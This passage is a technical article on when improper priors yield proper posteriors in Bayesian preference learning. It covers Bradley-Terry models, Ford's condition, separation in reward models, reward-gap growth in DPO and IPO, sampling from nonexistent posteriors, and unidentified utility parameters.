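# Improper priors and coherent Bayesian updating in learning human preferences

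## Learning preferences by Bayes' rule, and what makes a prior improper

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from what they choose, say or do. Much of the artificial intelligence research on it relies on Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. An agent that learns this way must start from a *prior*, which assigns weights to the possible answers before any evidence comes in. A designer who wants the agent to start without opinions may give every possible answer the same weight. If there are infinitely many possible answers, these weights add up to infinity instead of one, as probabilities would, and statisticians call the prior *improper*. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) traces the use of uniform weights to express ignorance back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. Improper priors are now routine in statistics, but whether they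 suit human preferences depends on how the learning works.

### Three hypotheses and two choices

Suppose a person with a free evening has three options: a concert (A), a walk (B) and an early night (C). An option can be anything a person can choose or compare, including a chatbot's answer or a five-year plan. A hypothesis about what this person values is a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for the options the person wants more. Utility functions belong to the preference-based reading of "human values", a phrase that *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls notoriously imprecise. The paper describes this reading as dominant in both theory and practice.

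Utilities are invisible, so the agent also needs a model of how they show up in choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)}+e^{u(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u(A)-u(B))}}$$

The probability of choosing A depends only on the utility difference $u(A)-u(B)$, which equals the log-odds of choosing A. If the difference is 0, the person picks A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% for a difference of 1, 88% for 2, and a little over 99% for 5. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes its present use in training language models, where human raters compare two responses to the same prompt and a reward function fitted to those comparisons serves as the utility.

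Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about the person and gives each a prior probability of one third. It then sees the person pick the concert over the walk and, on another evening, the walk over the early night.

| Hypothesis | u(A) | u(B) | u(C) | Prior | After A over B | After B over C as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 65% | 77% |
| H2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 24% | 10% |
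| H3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% | 11% | 13% |

The probabilities in the last two columns are the *posterior*, the agent's beliefs after the evidence. Bayes' rule produces them from the prior and the *likelihood*, which is the probability of the observed choices if a given hypothesis were true:

$$P(u\mid \text{data})=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid u)\,P(u)}{\sum_{u'}P(\text{data}\mid u')\,P(u')}$$

The likelihoods of choosing A over B are 0.73 under H1, 0.27 under H2 and 0.12 under H3. Multiplying each by its prior of one third and dividing by the total gives posteriors of 65%, 24% and 11%. The agent updates on the second choice in the same way, using the first posterior as the prior. It can now also predict a choice between A and C, which it has never seen. Averaging over the three hypotheses gives A a 72% chance of being chosen.

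The sum in the denominator makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. It also makes the absolute size of the prior weights irrelevant. If the designer had entered 10 for each of the three weights instead of 1/3, the common factor would have cancelled. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) makes the same observation for continuous priors. The arithmetic of Bayes' rule requires only relative weights, which makes it possible to use improper priors.

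The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent some people's preferences, whatever the prior. Log-odds add along a chain in this model, so someone who picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time must pick A over C 88% of the time. Fang and colleagues point out that the model has $n-1$ free parameters for $n$ options, while there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise choice probabilities. With three options, there are two parameters and three probabilities. No utility function fits a person who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

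### Noisy people and sequences of actions

People differ in how reliably they pick what they want. A *rationality parameter* $\beta$ accounts for this by making the probability of choosing an option $c$ proportional to $e^{\beta u(c)}$. At $\beta=0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows they become more likely to choose the best option. With a utility difference of 1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 raises the probability of choosing the better option from the 73% above to 95%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats Bradley-Terry as the case of two options with $\beta=1$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential form by assuming only that a person falls short of the best available reward by a certain average amount. The maximum-entropy distribution of choices, which adds no further assumption, is then exponential, and each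 size of shortfall corresponds to one value of $\beta$.

The value of $\beta$ matters a lot because only the product of $\beta$ and the utility difference affects choices. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the standard practice as using one fixed $\beta$ for the noisiness of all the feedback. The paper proposes raising or lowering $\beta$ for each comparison according to how much that judgment should be trusted.

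The same formula extends to sequences of actions, where the value of an action depends partly on what it makes possible later. In reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to collect reward, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward a person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting well from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The probability of the action is then proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses both versions, but cautions that, without further assumptions, they model someone who fails to optimise fully rather than someone who is still learning or exploring.

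Ramachandran and Amir put these pieces together in 2007 in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out, from someone's behaviour, which reward function they are pursuing. Earlier methods returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir objected that behaviour seldom contains enough information for that, and gave a small example in which an expert keeps steering back to one state, from which the next move may lead to any of three states. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the steering. They therefore computed a distribution over reward functions $R$:

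$$P(R\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(R)\prod_{(s,a)}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}}$$

Here $Q^*_R$ is the $Q$ of a person who acts optimally for $R$, and the product runs over the observed actions. The form of the fraction follows *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017). On simulated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the new method recovered rewards more accurately than the standard algorithm of 2000.

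The prior matters in this formula because an infinite number of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report Choi and Kim's result that most of the non-Bayesian algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under some prior. The Bayesian approach is still in use. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the prior and the posterior over rewards but replaces the slow sampling of 2007 with a faster approximation.

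### The uniform prior of 2007 and its bounds

Ramachandran and Amir suggested that a designer who is "completely agnostic" use a uniform prior over rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$ in every state. This is an ordinary probability distribution, because a constant density over a finite range can integrate to one. They added that a designer who does not want to specify $R_{\max}$ could try the improper prior $P(R)=1$ for all real reward vectors. They did not say when that would work, and their proof that the sampling finishes quickly covers only the bounded prior.

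Later "uniform" priors are mostly bounded as well. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant scales every measure of loss without changing the best behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) also restricts each reward to between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, and shows that the total value of any situation is then at most $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in absolute value.

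The bound is a substantive assumption. If the utilities of A, B and C lie between $-1$ and $1$, with $\beta=1$, no utility difference can exceed 2, so the agent is certain in advance that nobody picks their favourite over another option more than 88% of the time. Someone who chooses the concert over the walk on 99 evenings out of 100 has log-odds of about 4.6, which would require a utility difference of 4.6. The posterior will concentrate near the bounds but can't reach that difference. The size of the bounds also affects the likelihood. With $\beta$ held fixed, tighter bounds mean smaller differences in value, so the agent treats the same choices as closer to coin tosses. Ramachandran and Amir regarded the size as harmless because one can rescale the rewards afterwards without changing the optimal behaviour, which is true but doesn't account for this effect on the likelihood.

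### Proper priors, improper priors and the formal posterior

A *proper prior* is a distribution over hypotheses, held before the data, whose total mass is one. An *improper prior* is a weighting of hypotheses whose total mass is infinite. Let $x$ be the utility difference between A and B, and let the weighting be a constant $c$ over all real values of $x$. Then

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}c\,dx=\lim_{R\to\infty}2Rc=\infty\quad\text{if } c>0,$$

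$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}c\,dx=0\quad\text{if } c=0.$$

No constant gives a total of one. The usual fix for weights that do not sum to one is to divide them by their total, but this fails when the total is infinite.

One can still multiply the weighting by the likelihood. If the product has a finite integral, dividing by that integral gives a probability distribution called the *formal posterior*. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) defines it this way, and only when the integral is finite.

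A case where everything goes well helps to explain why statisticians like the device. Suppose that the person, instead of choosing, rates the difference between A and B directly, $n$ times, and that each rating equals the true difference plus normally distributed noise of variance 1. Start with a proper normal prior for the difference, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. The posterior, which Sosa and colleagues derive, is normal too, with

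$$\text{mean}=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+n\bar y}{1/\tau^2+n},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+n},$$

where $\bar y$ is the average rating. As $\tau^2$ grows the prior flattens out and $\mu$ drops from the formula, leaving mean $\bar y$ and variance $1/n$. The flat improper prior gives exactly this answer in one step. Two ratings of 2 and 4 produce a belief centred on 3 with variance one half, and the infinite mass has left no trace.

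Impropriety is distinct from both flatness and ignorance. The box prior is flat and proper. The weighting $e^{ax}$ is improper and, when $a$ is positive, grows without bound as $x$ increases, so it strongly favours large values of $x$. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié analyse this example in *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference, approximation of improper priors* (2026). After a single rating $y$, the formal posterior exists and has mean $y+a$. With $a=2$, if a person reports no difference between the concert and the walk, the agent estimates that they prefer the concert by two units. A *non-informative prior*, one chosen by some rule meant to express ignorance, may be proper or improper.

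### Why a designer would want an improper prior

The motive for learning preferences is a worry about whose values end up in the machine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has argued since his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that "putting in values" is the mistake to avoid, because values are hard to get right and an error could be catastrophic. Gardels reprints the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell instead proposes a machine that learns to predict which life each person would prefer. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he sets out three principles for it: its only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

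Starting out uncertain does not require a flat prior, let alone one with infinite mass. An agent whose prior gave most people a modest preference for staying alive would still satisfy the second principle. But any such prior reflects somebody's judgment, and so does the choice of bounds for a uniform prior. A designer who wants to avoid building in such judgments may well conclude that the cleanest choice is a flat prior with no bounds, which requires no numbers. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) also defends improper priors on statistical grounds, arguing that limits of Bayesian procedures often share their optimality and that a measure with infinite mass is much more robust than a proper prior with a very large variance.

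Some improper priors never yield a posterior, however much data arrives. The same work gives the example of the weighting $e^{\theta^2}$ for an unknown centre $\theta$, with observations from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The likelihood falls off only as a power of $\theta$, so the weighting always grows faster than the likelihood shrinks.

A more general difficulty is that the usual arguments for Bayesian reasoning are about probabilities. Sosa and colleagues set out five axioms on rational choice between uncertain options. These imply that degrees of belief obey the rules of probability, that conditioning on the evidence is the only consistent way to revise them, and that the agent should maximise expected utility. Those rules require a total mass of one, so the theorem does not apply to an agent with an improper prior. Even before the first observation,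 such an agent has no probabilities to act on. Under a flat weighting of all utility differences, the hypotheses on which the person prefers A to B have infinite mass, as do those on which A is ahead by more than 100, and the opposites of both. Dividing any of these masses by the infinite total does not give a probability.

This problem disappears once data arrive and the formal posterior exists. But Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié call a proper posterior "only a first requirement", since improper priors can make posterior beliefs conflict systematically with the behaviour of the data, which cannot happen with a proper prior.

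A designer considering an improper prior over utilities therefore has three separate things to check. The first is whether a posterior exists for the choices the person actually made, which depends on whether an integral is finite. The second is whether the posterior, or the decision the agent bases on it, depends on arbitrary choices, such as the scale of the utilities or whether the prior is flat over utility differences or over choice probabilities. (The Jeffreys prior removes the dependence on parameterization.) The third is whether the resulting beliefs are coherent, or whether a bettor could assemble a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose it money whatever happens. Passing one check does not guarantee passing the others. For example, the weighting $e^{ax}$ gives a proper posterior after a single rating, but the estimate is still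 off by $a$.

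## When comparisons turn a flat prior into a usable posterior

Whether a flat prior yields a proper posterior depends on which choices a person made. For a pair of options, one choice of each is enough, but the posterior stays improper if the person always chose the same option, even a hundred times.

### One pair of options

Suppose a person chooses the concert (A) over the walk (B) on $w$ evenings, and the walk over the concert on $l$ evenings. Let $x=u(A)-u(B)$, with a prior that is flat over all real values of $x$, and let $\theta=1/(1+e^{-x})$ be the probability of choosing A. The likelihood is $\theta^w(1-\theta)^l$. To normalise it, the agent has to integrate over $x$:

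$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\theta^{w}(1-\theta)^{l}\,dx=\int_0^1\theta^{w-1}(1-\theta)^{l-1}\,d\theta=B(w,l)$$

The exponents drop by one because $dx=d\theta/[\theta(1-\theta)]$. The result is the beta function, which equals $(w-1)!\,(l-1)!/(w+l-1)!$ when $w$ and $l$ are both at least one and is infinite when either is zero. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, identifies this flat weighting as the Haldane prior, which dates from 1932 and is supposed to correspond to "total ignorance".

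With five choices of A and one of B over six evenings, the integral is 1/5, so the formal posterior exists, and the beliefs it gives are sensible. The mean choice probability is $w/(w+l)=5/6$, the same as the observed frequency. The utility difference has a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and the agent is 97% sure that the person prefers A.

With five choices of A and none of B, there is no posterior. As $x$ grows, the likelihood $\theta^5$ levels off at 1 instead of falling back to zero, so each further unit of $x$ adds almost a full unit to the integral. Restricting $x$ to values between $-R$ and $R$ makes the integral finite, but then the answer depends heavily on $R$:

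| Bound $R$ | Mean utility difference | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.9 | 97.5% |
| 100 | 51 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 501 | 99.98% |

The mean utility difference is roughly half of whatever bound the designer picked, whereas with normally distributed ratings, widening the prior led to a stable answer.

A record in which every choice is the same has no posterior, even at 100 to 0. A record of 1 to 1 does have one, because $B(1,1)=1$, and it makes every choice probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The flat prior is therefore most likely to leave the agent without a posterior when a person's preferences are clearest. Someone who picks the concert 73% of the time will make five identical choices in a row about 21% of the time. Someone who picks it 99% of the time will do so about 95% of the time, and even after 100 evenings there is a 37% chance that the agent has no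 posterior.

Improper priors that are not flat can require more comparisons than the flat prior does. Under the weighting $e^{ax}$, the integral becomes $B(w+a,\,l-a)$, which is finite only when $l > a$. With $a=2$, the agent therefore needs at least three choices of option B before it has a proper posterior.

The same records are a problem for *maximum likelihood*, which picks the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, gives the example of a player who beats another in all five of their games. The maximum likelihood estimate of the first player's winning probability is then 1, which corresponds to an infinite gap in ability. Glickman says this summarizes the likelihood faithfully but is rarely a satisfactory prediction, since the other player might still win the next game.

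### Ford's condition for many options

In 1957 Ford worked out when the maximum-likelihood estimate is finite for any number of options. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state the condition that there must be no way to divide the options into two groups so that one group won every comparison between them or the groups were never compared. Equivalently, the data must be strongly connected, with a chain of recorded wins from every option to every other. Whelan notes that the posterior under a flat prior is normalisable under the same condition.

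It is not obvious that a question about a maximum and a question about an integral should have the same answer, but the reason is fairly short. Choices reveal only differences in utility, so let the designer fix one option's utility at zero and put a flat prior on the other $n-1$. (*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that Ford's condition stays the same under other constraints of this kind.)

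If the condition fails, some group of options never lost to an option outside it. Raising the utility of every option in that group by the same amount $t$ doesn't change the probability of any observed result within the group or among the remaining options. It makes every observed result between the two groups more probable, because the raised group won those comparisons. The likelihood therefore never falls as $t$ goes to infinity, so it has no unique finite maximum. Its integral is also infinite, because the likelihood stays above some positive constant along an infinitely long strip.

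Now suppose the data are strongly connected, and take any set of utilities whose highest and lowest values are $M$ apart. A chain of recorded wins leads from the lowest option to the highest in at most $n-1$ steps. At some step, an option must have beaten one whose utility was at least $M/(n-1)$ higher. The probability of that choice is less than $e^{-M/(n-1)}$. Since the other probabilities are at most 1, this gives

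$$P(\text{data}\mid u)<e^{-M/(n-1)}.$$

A likelihood that shrinks exponentially in every direction has a finite integral, and its maximum lies at finite utilities.

The two choices from the earlier example, A over B and B over C, fail this test. They were enough for a posterior when the prior was proper, but with a flat prior over all utilities they give nothing, because A never lost. A third choice may or may not help:

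| Recorded choices | Group that never lost to the rest | Maximum-likelihood choice probabilities | Posterior under a flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C | A | 100% for both recorded choices | None |
| A over B, B over C, B over A | A and B | 50% between A and B, 100% for B over C | None |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | None | 50% for every pair | Exists |

In the last row, the normalising integral is $\pi^2/4$. Each utility difference has a posterior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the agent treats the three options as equal on average but is very unsure about it. The posterior became proper only when the person made a choice that contradicted the earlier ones by completing a cycle. In the middle row, the agent could still learn about A and B by leaving C out, since A and B have each beaten the other. Butler and Whelan's procedure does something similar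 for maximum likelihood by removing the comparisons whose fitted probability is 0 or 1 and estimating utilities from the rest.

A designer can make Ford's condition likely to hold by choosing the comparisons well, but can't guarantee it. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the options through comparisons is not enough, and that one can check the condition only once the results are in. Fang and colleagues report that, as the number of options grows, the condition holds with high probability if the comparisons connect the options well.

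In *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*, Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009) proved necessary and sufficient conditions of this type beyond the Bradley-Terry model, for a wide class of models in which people choose among several options by utility. Their theorem covers improper priors with bounded density, which include the flat prior but not $e^{ax}$.

*Propriety of posterior distribution for dichotomous quantal response models* (Chen and Shao, 2001) gives conditions for a proper posterior when responses are yes or no. For comparison data, the conditions require that the comparisons link all the options and that some set of positive weights on the recorded choices makes every option's weighted wins equal its weighted losses. Equal weights work for the circle of three choices. If A is chosen over B five times and B over A once, the single choice of B needs five times the weight of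 each of the others. No weights work for A over B and B over C, because A has wins and no losses. When the conditions hold, the posterior means and variances are also finite, as *Geometric ergodicity of Polya-Gamma Gibbs sampler for Bayesian logistic regression* (2018) notes.

### Preference labels for language models

Ford's condition is easy to meet on a leaderboard where the options being compared are chatbots, because an established chatbot will have both won and lost many comparisons. A new chatbot is an exception until it has won at least one comparison and lost at least one.

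*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) describes the common practice of generating a few answers to each prompt, then having people label either one pair of answers or all the pairs. Suppose a designer gives each answer its own utility, with a flat prior. If each prompt has two answers and one label, one answer has won its only comparison and the other has lost it. No prompt then satisfies Ford's condition, and any prompts added in the same way also fail it.

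Labelling every pair once does little better. Three answers to a prompt produce three labels, and the answers are strongly connected only if the labels form a cycle. If the answers have utilities 2, 1 and 0, this happens about 13% of the time. The posterior for the whole dataset exists only if the labels form a cycle for every prompt, so it cannot exist if the labellers are consistent.

Some comparison designs can't turn a flat prior into a usable posterior, whatever the labels are. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry utilities to comparisons that form a spanning tree, which links all the candidates using as few comparisons as possible. A tree contains no loops, so the results always fit a perfect ranking and the likelihood has no finite maximum. The paper's penalty on large utilities keeps the estimates finite.

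In practice, reward models compute rewards from features that answers share instead of giving each answer a separate utility, so they can score answers nobody has compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes training such a model as logistic regression on reward differences. In logistic regression, the counterpart of a group that never loses is *separation*, which occurs when some setting of the weights never scores a rejected answer above the chosen one and scores at least one chosen answer strictly higher. Separation is *complete* if every chosen answer scores strictly higher.

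Suppose the reward is a single weight $v$ times the length of the answer. If labellers picked the longer answer in every comparison, the likelihood keeps rising as $v$ grows, and under a flat prior over $v$ the posterior cannot be normalised. One comparison in which the shorter answer won would make it normalisable. Sharing features across prompts can therefore help a great deal, because such a comparison on one prompt limits the rewards on all the others.

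But this helps less as the number of features grows. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, and the feature differences between the paired answers are linearly independent, some setting of the weights separates the data completely, whichever answers the labellers picked. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, but a similar problem arises if the last step multiplies learned features by adjustable weights. Once such a network ranks every training pair correctly, doubling those weights doubles the difference in score within every pair and raises the likelihood again.

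### Unbounded reward gaps

Reward models are usually trained by maximum likelihood, not by computing a posterior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard version, which puts no bounds on the scores. On separated data, a flat prior gives no proper posterior, and the same problem appears in training as reward gaps that keep growing for as long as training continues.

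The growth is slow, so it is easy to miss. For one pair with a single label, the training loss is $\log(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in reward between the chosen and the rejected answer. The slope of this loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-g}$ but never reaches zero. If training adjusts $g$ directly in small steps, going from 0 to 10 takes about 145 times as many steps as going from 0 to 5. The gap in a finished reward model may therefore partly reflect how long training ran, as well as how strongly people preferred the chosen answer.

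*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models. Its method adds a term that rules out solutions at exactly 0 or 1 and slows the growth of the reward gap.

In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the gaps affect the language model itself. DPO skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It treats $\tau\log[\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)]$ as the reward of answer $y$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model gives this answer, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and $\tau$ is meant to control how far the two may drift apart. If $g$ is the reward gap between a chosen answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, rearranging gives

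$$\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi(y^-)}=\frac{\pi_0(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\,e^{g/\tau}.$$

With $\tau=0.1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 22,000. As the gap goes to infinity, the probability of the rejected answer goes to zero, however large $\tau$ is. So the term that was supposed to keep the model near its reference only changes how quickly training approaches this limit. Given a flexible enough model and long enough training, one label from one person could eliminate an answer completely.

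Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed an early response to this problem, identity preference optimisation (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), the loss for each comparison is $(g-\tfrac12)^2$, so training pulls the gap $g$ towards one half and penalises overshooting. The survey also reports that in the IPO paper's experiment on a small synthetic problem, DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

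IPO can handle answers that always win, but not answers that nobody compared. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example with three answers, of which people compare only two. IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two, but the model can still shift probability to the third, so its divergence from the reference model can be unbounded. In Ford's terms, the third answer forms a group that was never compared with the others.

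More recent theory often rules the problem out by assumption. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a finite optimal reward from the assumption that every true choice probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Han and colleagues restrict the parameters to a bounded set. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that the optimal log-odds are infinite when a preference is certain, and proves its finite-sample guarantees for scores clipped at a set limit.

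The assumption about true probabilities is plausible, since people do make mistakes and change their minds, but it concerns unlimited data. The person who picks the concert 73% of the time has moderate preferences, yet a fifth of the time their first five choices still imply an infinite gap. Limits on the parameters or scores do work on finite data, but as with the bound $R$ above, the designer's limit may then determine the size of the gap.

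In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) found that rewards are easier to learn when the margins between answers are larger. But with a flat prior, larger margins make it harder to obtain a posterior at all, because they make upsets rarer.

### Sampling from a posterior that does not exist

With many options or features, software draws random samples meant to come from the posterior instead of computing the normalising integral directly. It may produce such samples even when no posterior exists.

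*Gibbs sampling*, a common method, updates one unknown (or one block of unknowns) at a time by drawing it from its distribution given the current values of the others. Each of these conditional distributions can be proper even when the joint distribution is not. Hobert and Casella, in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling* (1996), use the function $e^{-xy}$ for positive $x$ and $y$ as an example. For any fixed $y$, it gives an exponential distribution for $x$, and for any fixed $x$, it gives one for $y$. The integral over both is infinite, but a program that alternates between the two conditional distributions will run indefinitely without an error.

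The main demonstration used simulated data: seven groups of five observations, with a true variance of 5 between groups and 2 within them. The priors were standard improper ones for which the posterior was already known not to exist, because it would have infinite mass where the variance between groups is near zero. The sampler first ran for 15,000 steps to give any problems time to appear, and none did. The next 1,000 draws produced smooth, believable histograms for both variances.

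Starting the sampler with an absurdly small between-group variance, $10^{-50}$, did reveal a problem, because the variance had fallen to about $10^{-122}$ after 20,000 steps. But after a million steps it was back in a reasonable range, so someone who looked only at the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong. Hobert and Casella found that several published analyses had already reported results from posteriors that did not exist.

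Hobert and Casella proved that such a sampler cannot converge in the usual sense, because the probability of finding it in any bounded region around its starting point goes to zero as the run gets longer. The usual convergence checks are little use here because they are designed to detect when a sampler has converged, on the assumption that it eventually will. Hobert and Casella also tried to design checks for this problem, but these tended to work only when the problem was already visible in the sampler's output.

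The same problem can arise with preference data. The Pólya-Gamma sampler, a standard Gibbs sampler for logistic regression, alternates between drawing the utilities and drawing a set of auxiliary variables. With five choices of A, none of B and a flat prior, both steps draw from proper distributions, so the program runs normally. Once the utility difference is large, each draw is on average about 0.4 higher than the one before, with random jumps that get bigger as the difference grows. The reported mean therefore depends on how long the sampler runs. A designer who looked at the utilities might notice this, but the predicted choice probability would stay close to 100%, which seems reasonable for someone who has always chosen the concert.

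It is safer to check the data before sampling. For separate utilities, Butler and Whelan's method traces which options connect to which through chains of wins, in time that grows with the cube of the number of options. For rewards built from features, a linear program can detect separation. If the data fail the check, the designer needs more comparisons or a different prior, because running the sampler longer will not help.

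## What choices cannot reveal about a utility function

If someone has always chosen the concert over the walk, seeing them choose the walk once is enough for a flat prior to yield a proper posterior. But four changes to a hypothesis about a person's values leave the probability of every choice unchanged, so no amount of choice data can provide evidence for or against them.

| Change to the hypothesis | What stays the same |
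|---|---|
| Add a constant to every utility | Every utility difference |
| Multiply the utilities by $k$ and divide the rationality parameter $\beta$ by $k$ | Every product of $\beta$ and a utility difference |
| Add potential shaping to the rewards (explained below) | Every difference in long-run value between actions open in the same situation |
| Replace the utilities and also the theory of how the person acts on them | The actions themselves |

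Statisticians call a quantity *unidentified* if it can vary without affecting the likelihood. Constants, scales and potentials can be arbitrarily large, which causes problems for improper priors in particular. Replacing one theory of behaviour with another causes problems for proper priors too.

### Adding a constant

Suppose a designer puts a flat prior on $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ separately, instead of on their difference $x$. The person has chosen the concert five times and the walk once, which gave a normalising integral of 1/5 when the prior covered only $x$. Now there is a second unknown, the level $t=u(B)$, and the likelihood does not depend on it:

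$$\int\!\!\int \theta^5(1-\theta)\,dx\,dt=\frac15\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}dt=\infty$$

Another hundred evenings would replace 1/5 with some other finite number and do nothing to the second factor.

The same thing happens with any unidentified direction. Describe each hypothesis by $a$, which covers everything that affects choices, and $t$, its position along the unidentified direction. If the likelihood is $L(a)$ and the prior $g(a)$ is flat in $t$, the total mass is

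$$\int\!\!\int L(a)\,g(a)\,da\,dt=\left[\int L(a)\,g(a)\,da\right]\left[\int dt\right].$$

The first factor is positive for any possible data, and the second is infinite if $t$ has no bounds. The posterior therefore has infinite mass for every data set, however large. Strongly connected data make only the first factor finite, so Ford's condition is useful only after the designer has fixed one option's utility.

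*Problematic Posteriors*, a chapter in the manual for the Bayesian computation program Stan, describes the same failure in a regression with two intercepts where only one is needed. Raising one intercept and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, and the improper posterior appears in plots as a ridge.

The argument requires the prior to be flat along the whole direction that the data cannot determine. *On MCMC mixing for predictive inference under unidentified transformation models* (2024) proves that the posterior is proper in an unidentified model with a flat prior on the regression coefficients. That prior is flat over only some of the parameters, so it need not be flat along the undetermined direction.

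Pukdee and colleagues note that comparisons determine a language model's reward scores only up to an added constant. Since labellers compare answers to the same prompt, this constant can differ between prompts, and a dataset with 100,000 prompts can have 100,000 unidentified constants. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, the labels alone are not evidence that the first answer is better.

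### The rationality parameter

A designer who doesn't know how reliably a person chooses might treat $\beta$ as unknown too. With $n$ options, the designer could fix one utility at zero, put a flat prior on the other $n-1$, and give $\beta$ a prior proportional to $\beta^q$. Setting $q=0$ makes the prior on $\beta$ flat, and $q=-1$ gives the $1/\beta$ prior that statisticians often use for a positive scale parameter.

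Changing variables from $u$ to the product $v=\beta u$ brings in a factor of $1/\beta$ for each free utility:

$$\int_0^\infty\!\!\int L(\beta u)\,\beta^q\,du\,d\beta=\left[\int L(v)\,dv\right]\left[\int_0^\infty \beta^{\,q-(n-1)}\,d\beta\right]$$

The last integral is of a power of $\beta$ from zero to infinity. It diverges at the upper end if the exponent is above $-1$, at zero if the exponent is below $-1$, and at both ends if the exponent is exactly $-1$, so no choice of $q$ or amount of data can make it converge.

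*Observational nonidentifiability, generalized likelihood and free energy* (2020) describes the same problem in another model. The calculation cannot get past its first step with a flat or $1/h$ prior on an unidentified parameter $h$, but it can proceed with a proper prior.

A proper prior on $\beta$ alone may still fail. Suppose there are three options and the designer gives $\beta$ the density $e^{-\beta}$. The remaining integral, $\int_0^\infty \beta^{-2}e^{-\beta}\,d\beta$, is infinite because of the values near zero. A person with a tiny $\beta$ needs enormous utilities to produce the observed choices, and a flat prior over utilities puts a great deal of mass on them. More options make this worse, since each one adds another factor of $1/\beta$. Restricting $\beta$ to a range such as 0.5 to 2 avoids the problem.

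Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that fixing $\beta$ at a wrong value only rescales the learned reward, so the agent still ranks all plans correctly in the environment where it learned. They also proved that any other kind of error in this model of noisy choice can make part of the ranking wrong.

### Potential shaping

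When a person acts over time, there are more ways to change the rewards without changing the behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, came to this from the other side. Engineers often add extra rewards to help a learning system find its way, and badly chosen ones teach it the wrong behaviour. The paper identified a kind of addition that is always safe. Take any function $\Phi$ that gives each situation a number, the *potential*, and replace the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

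$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

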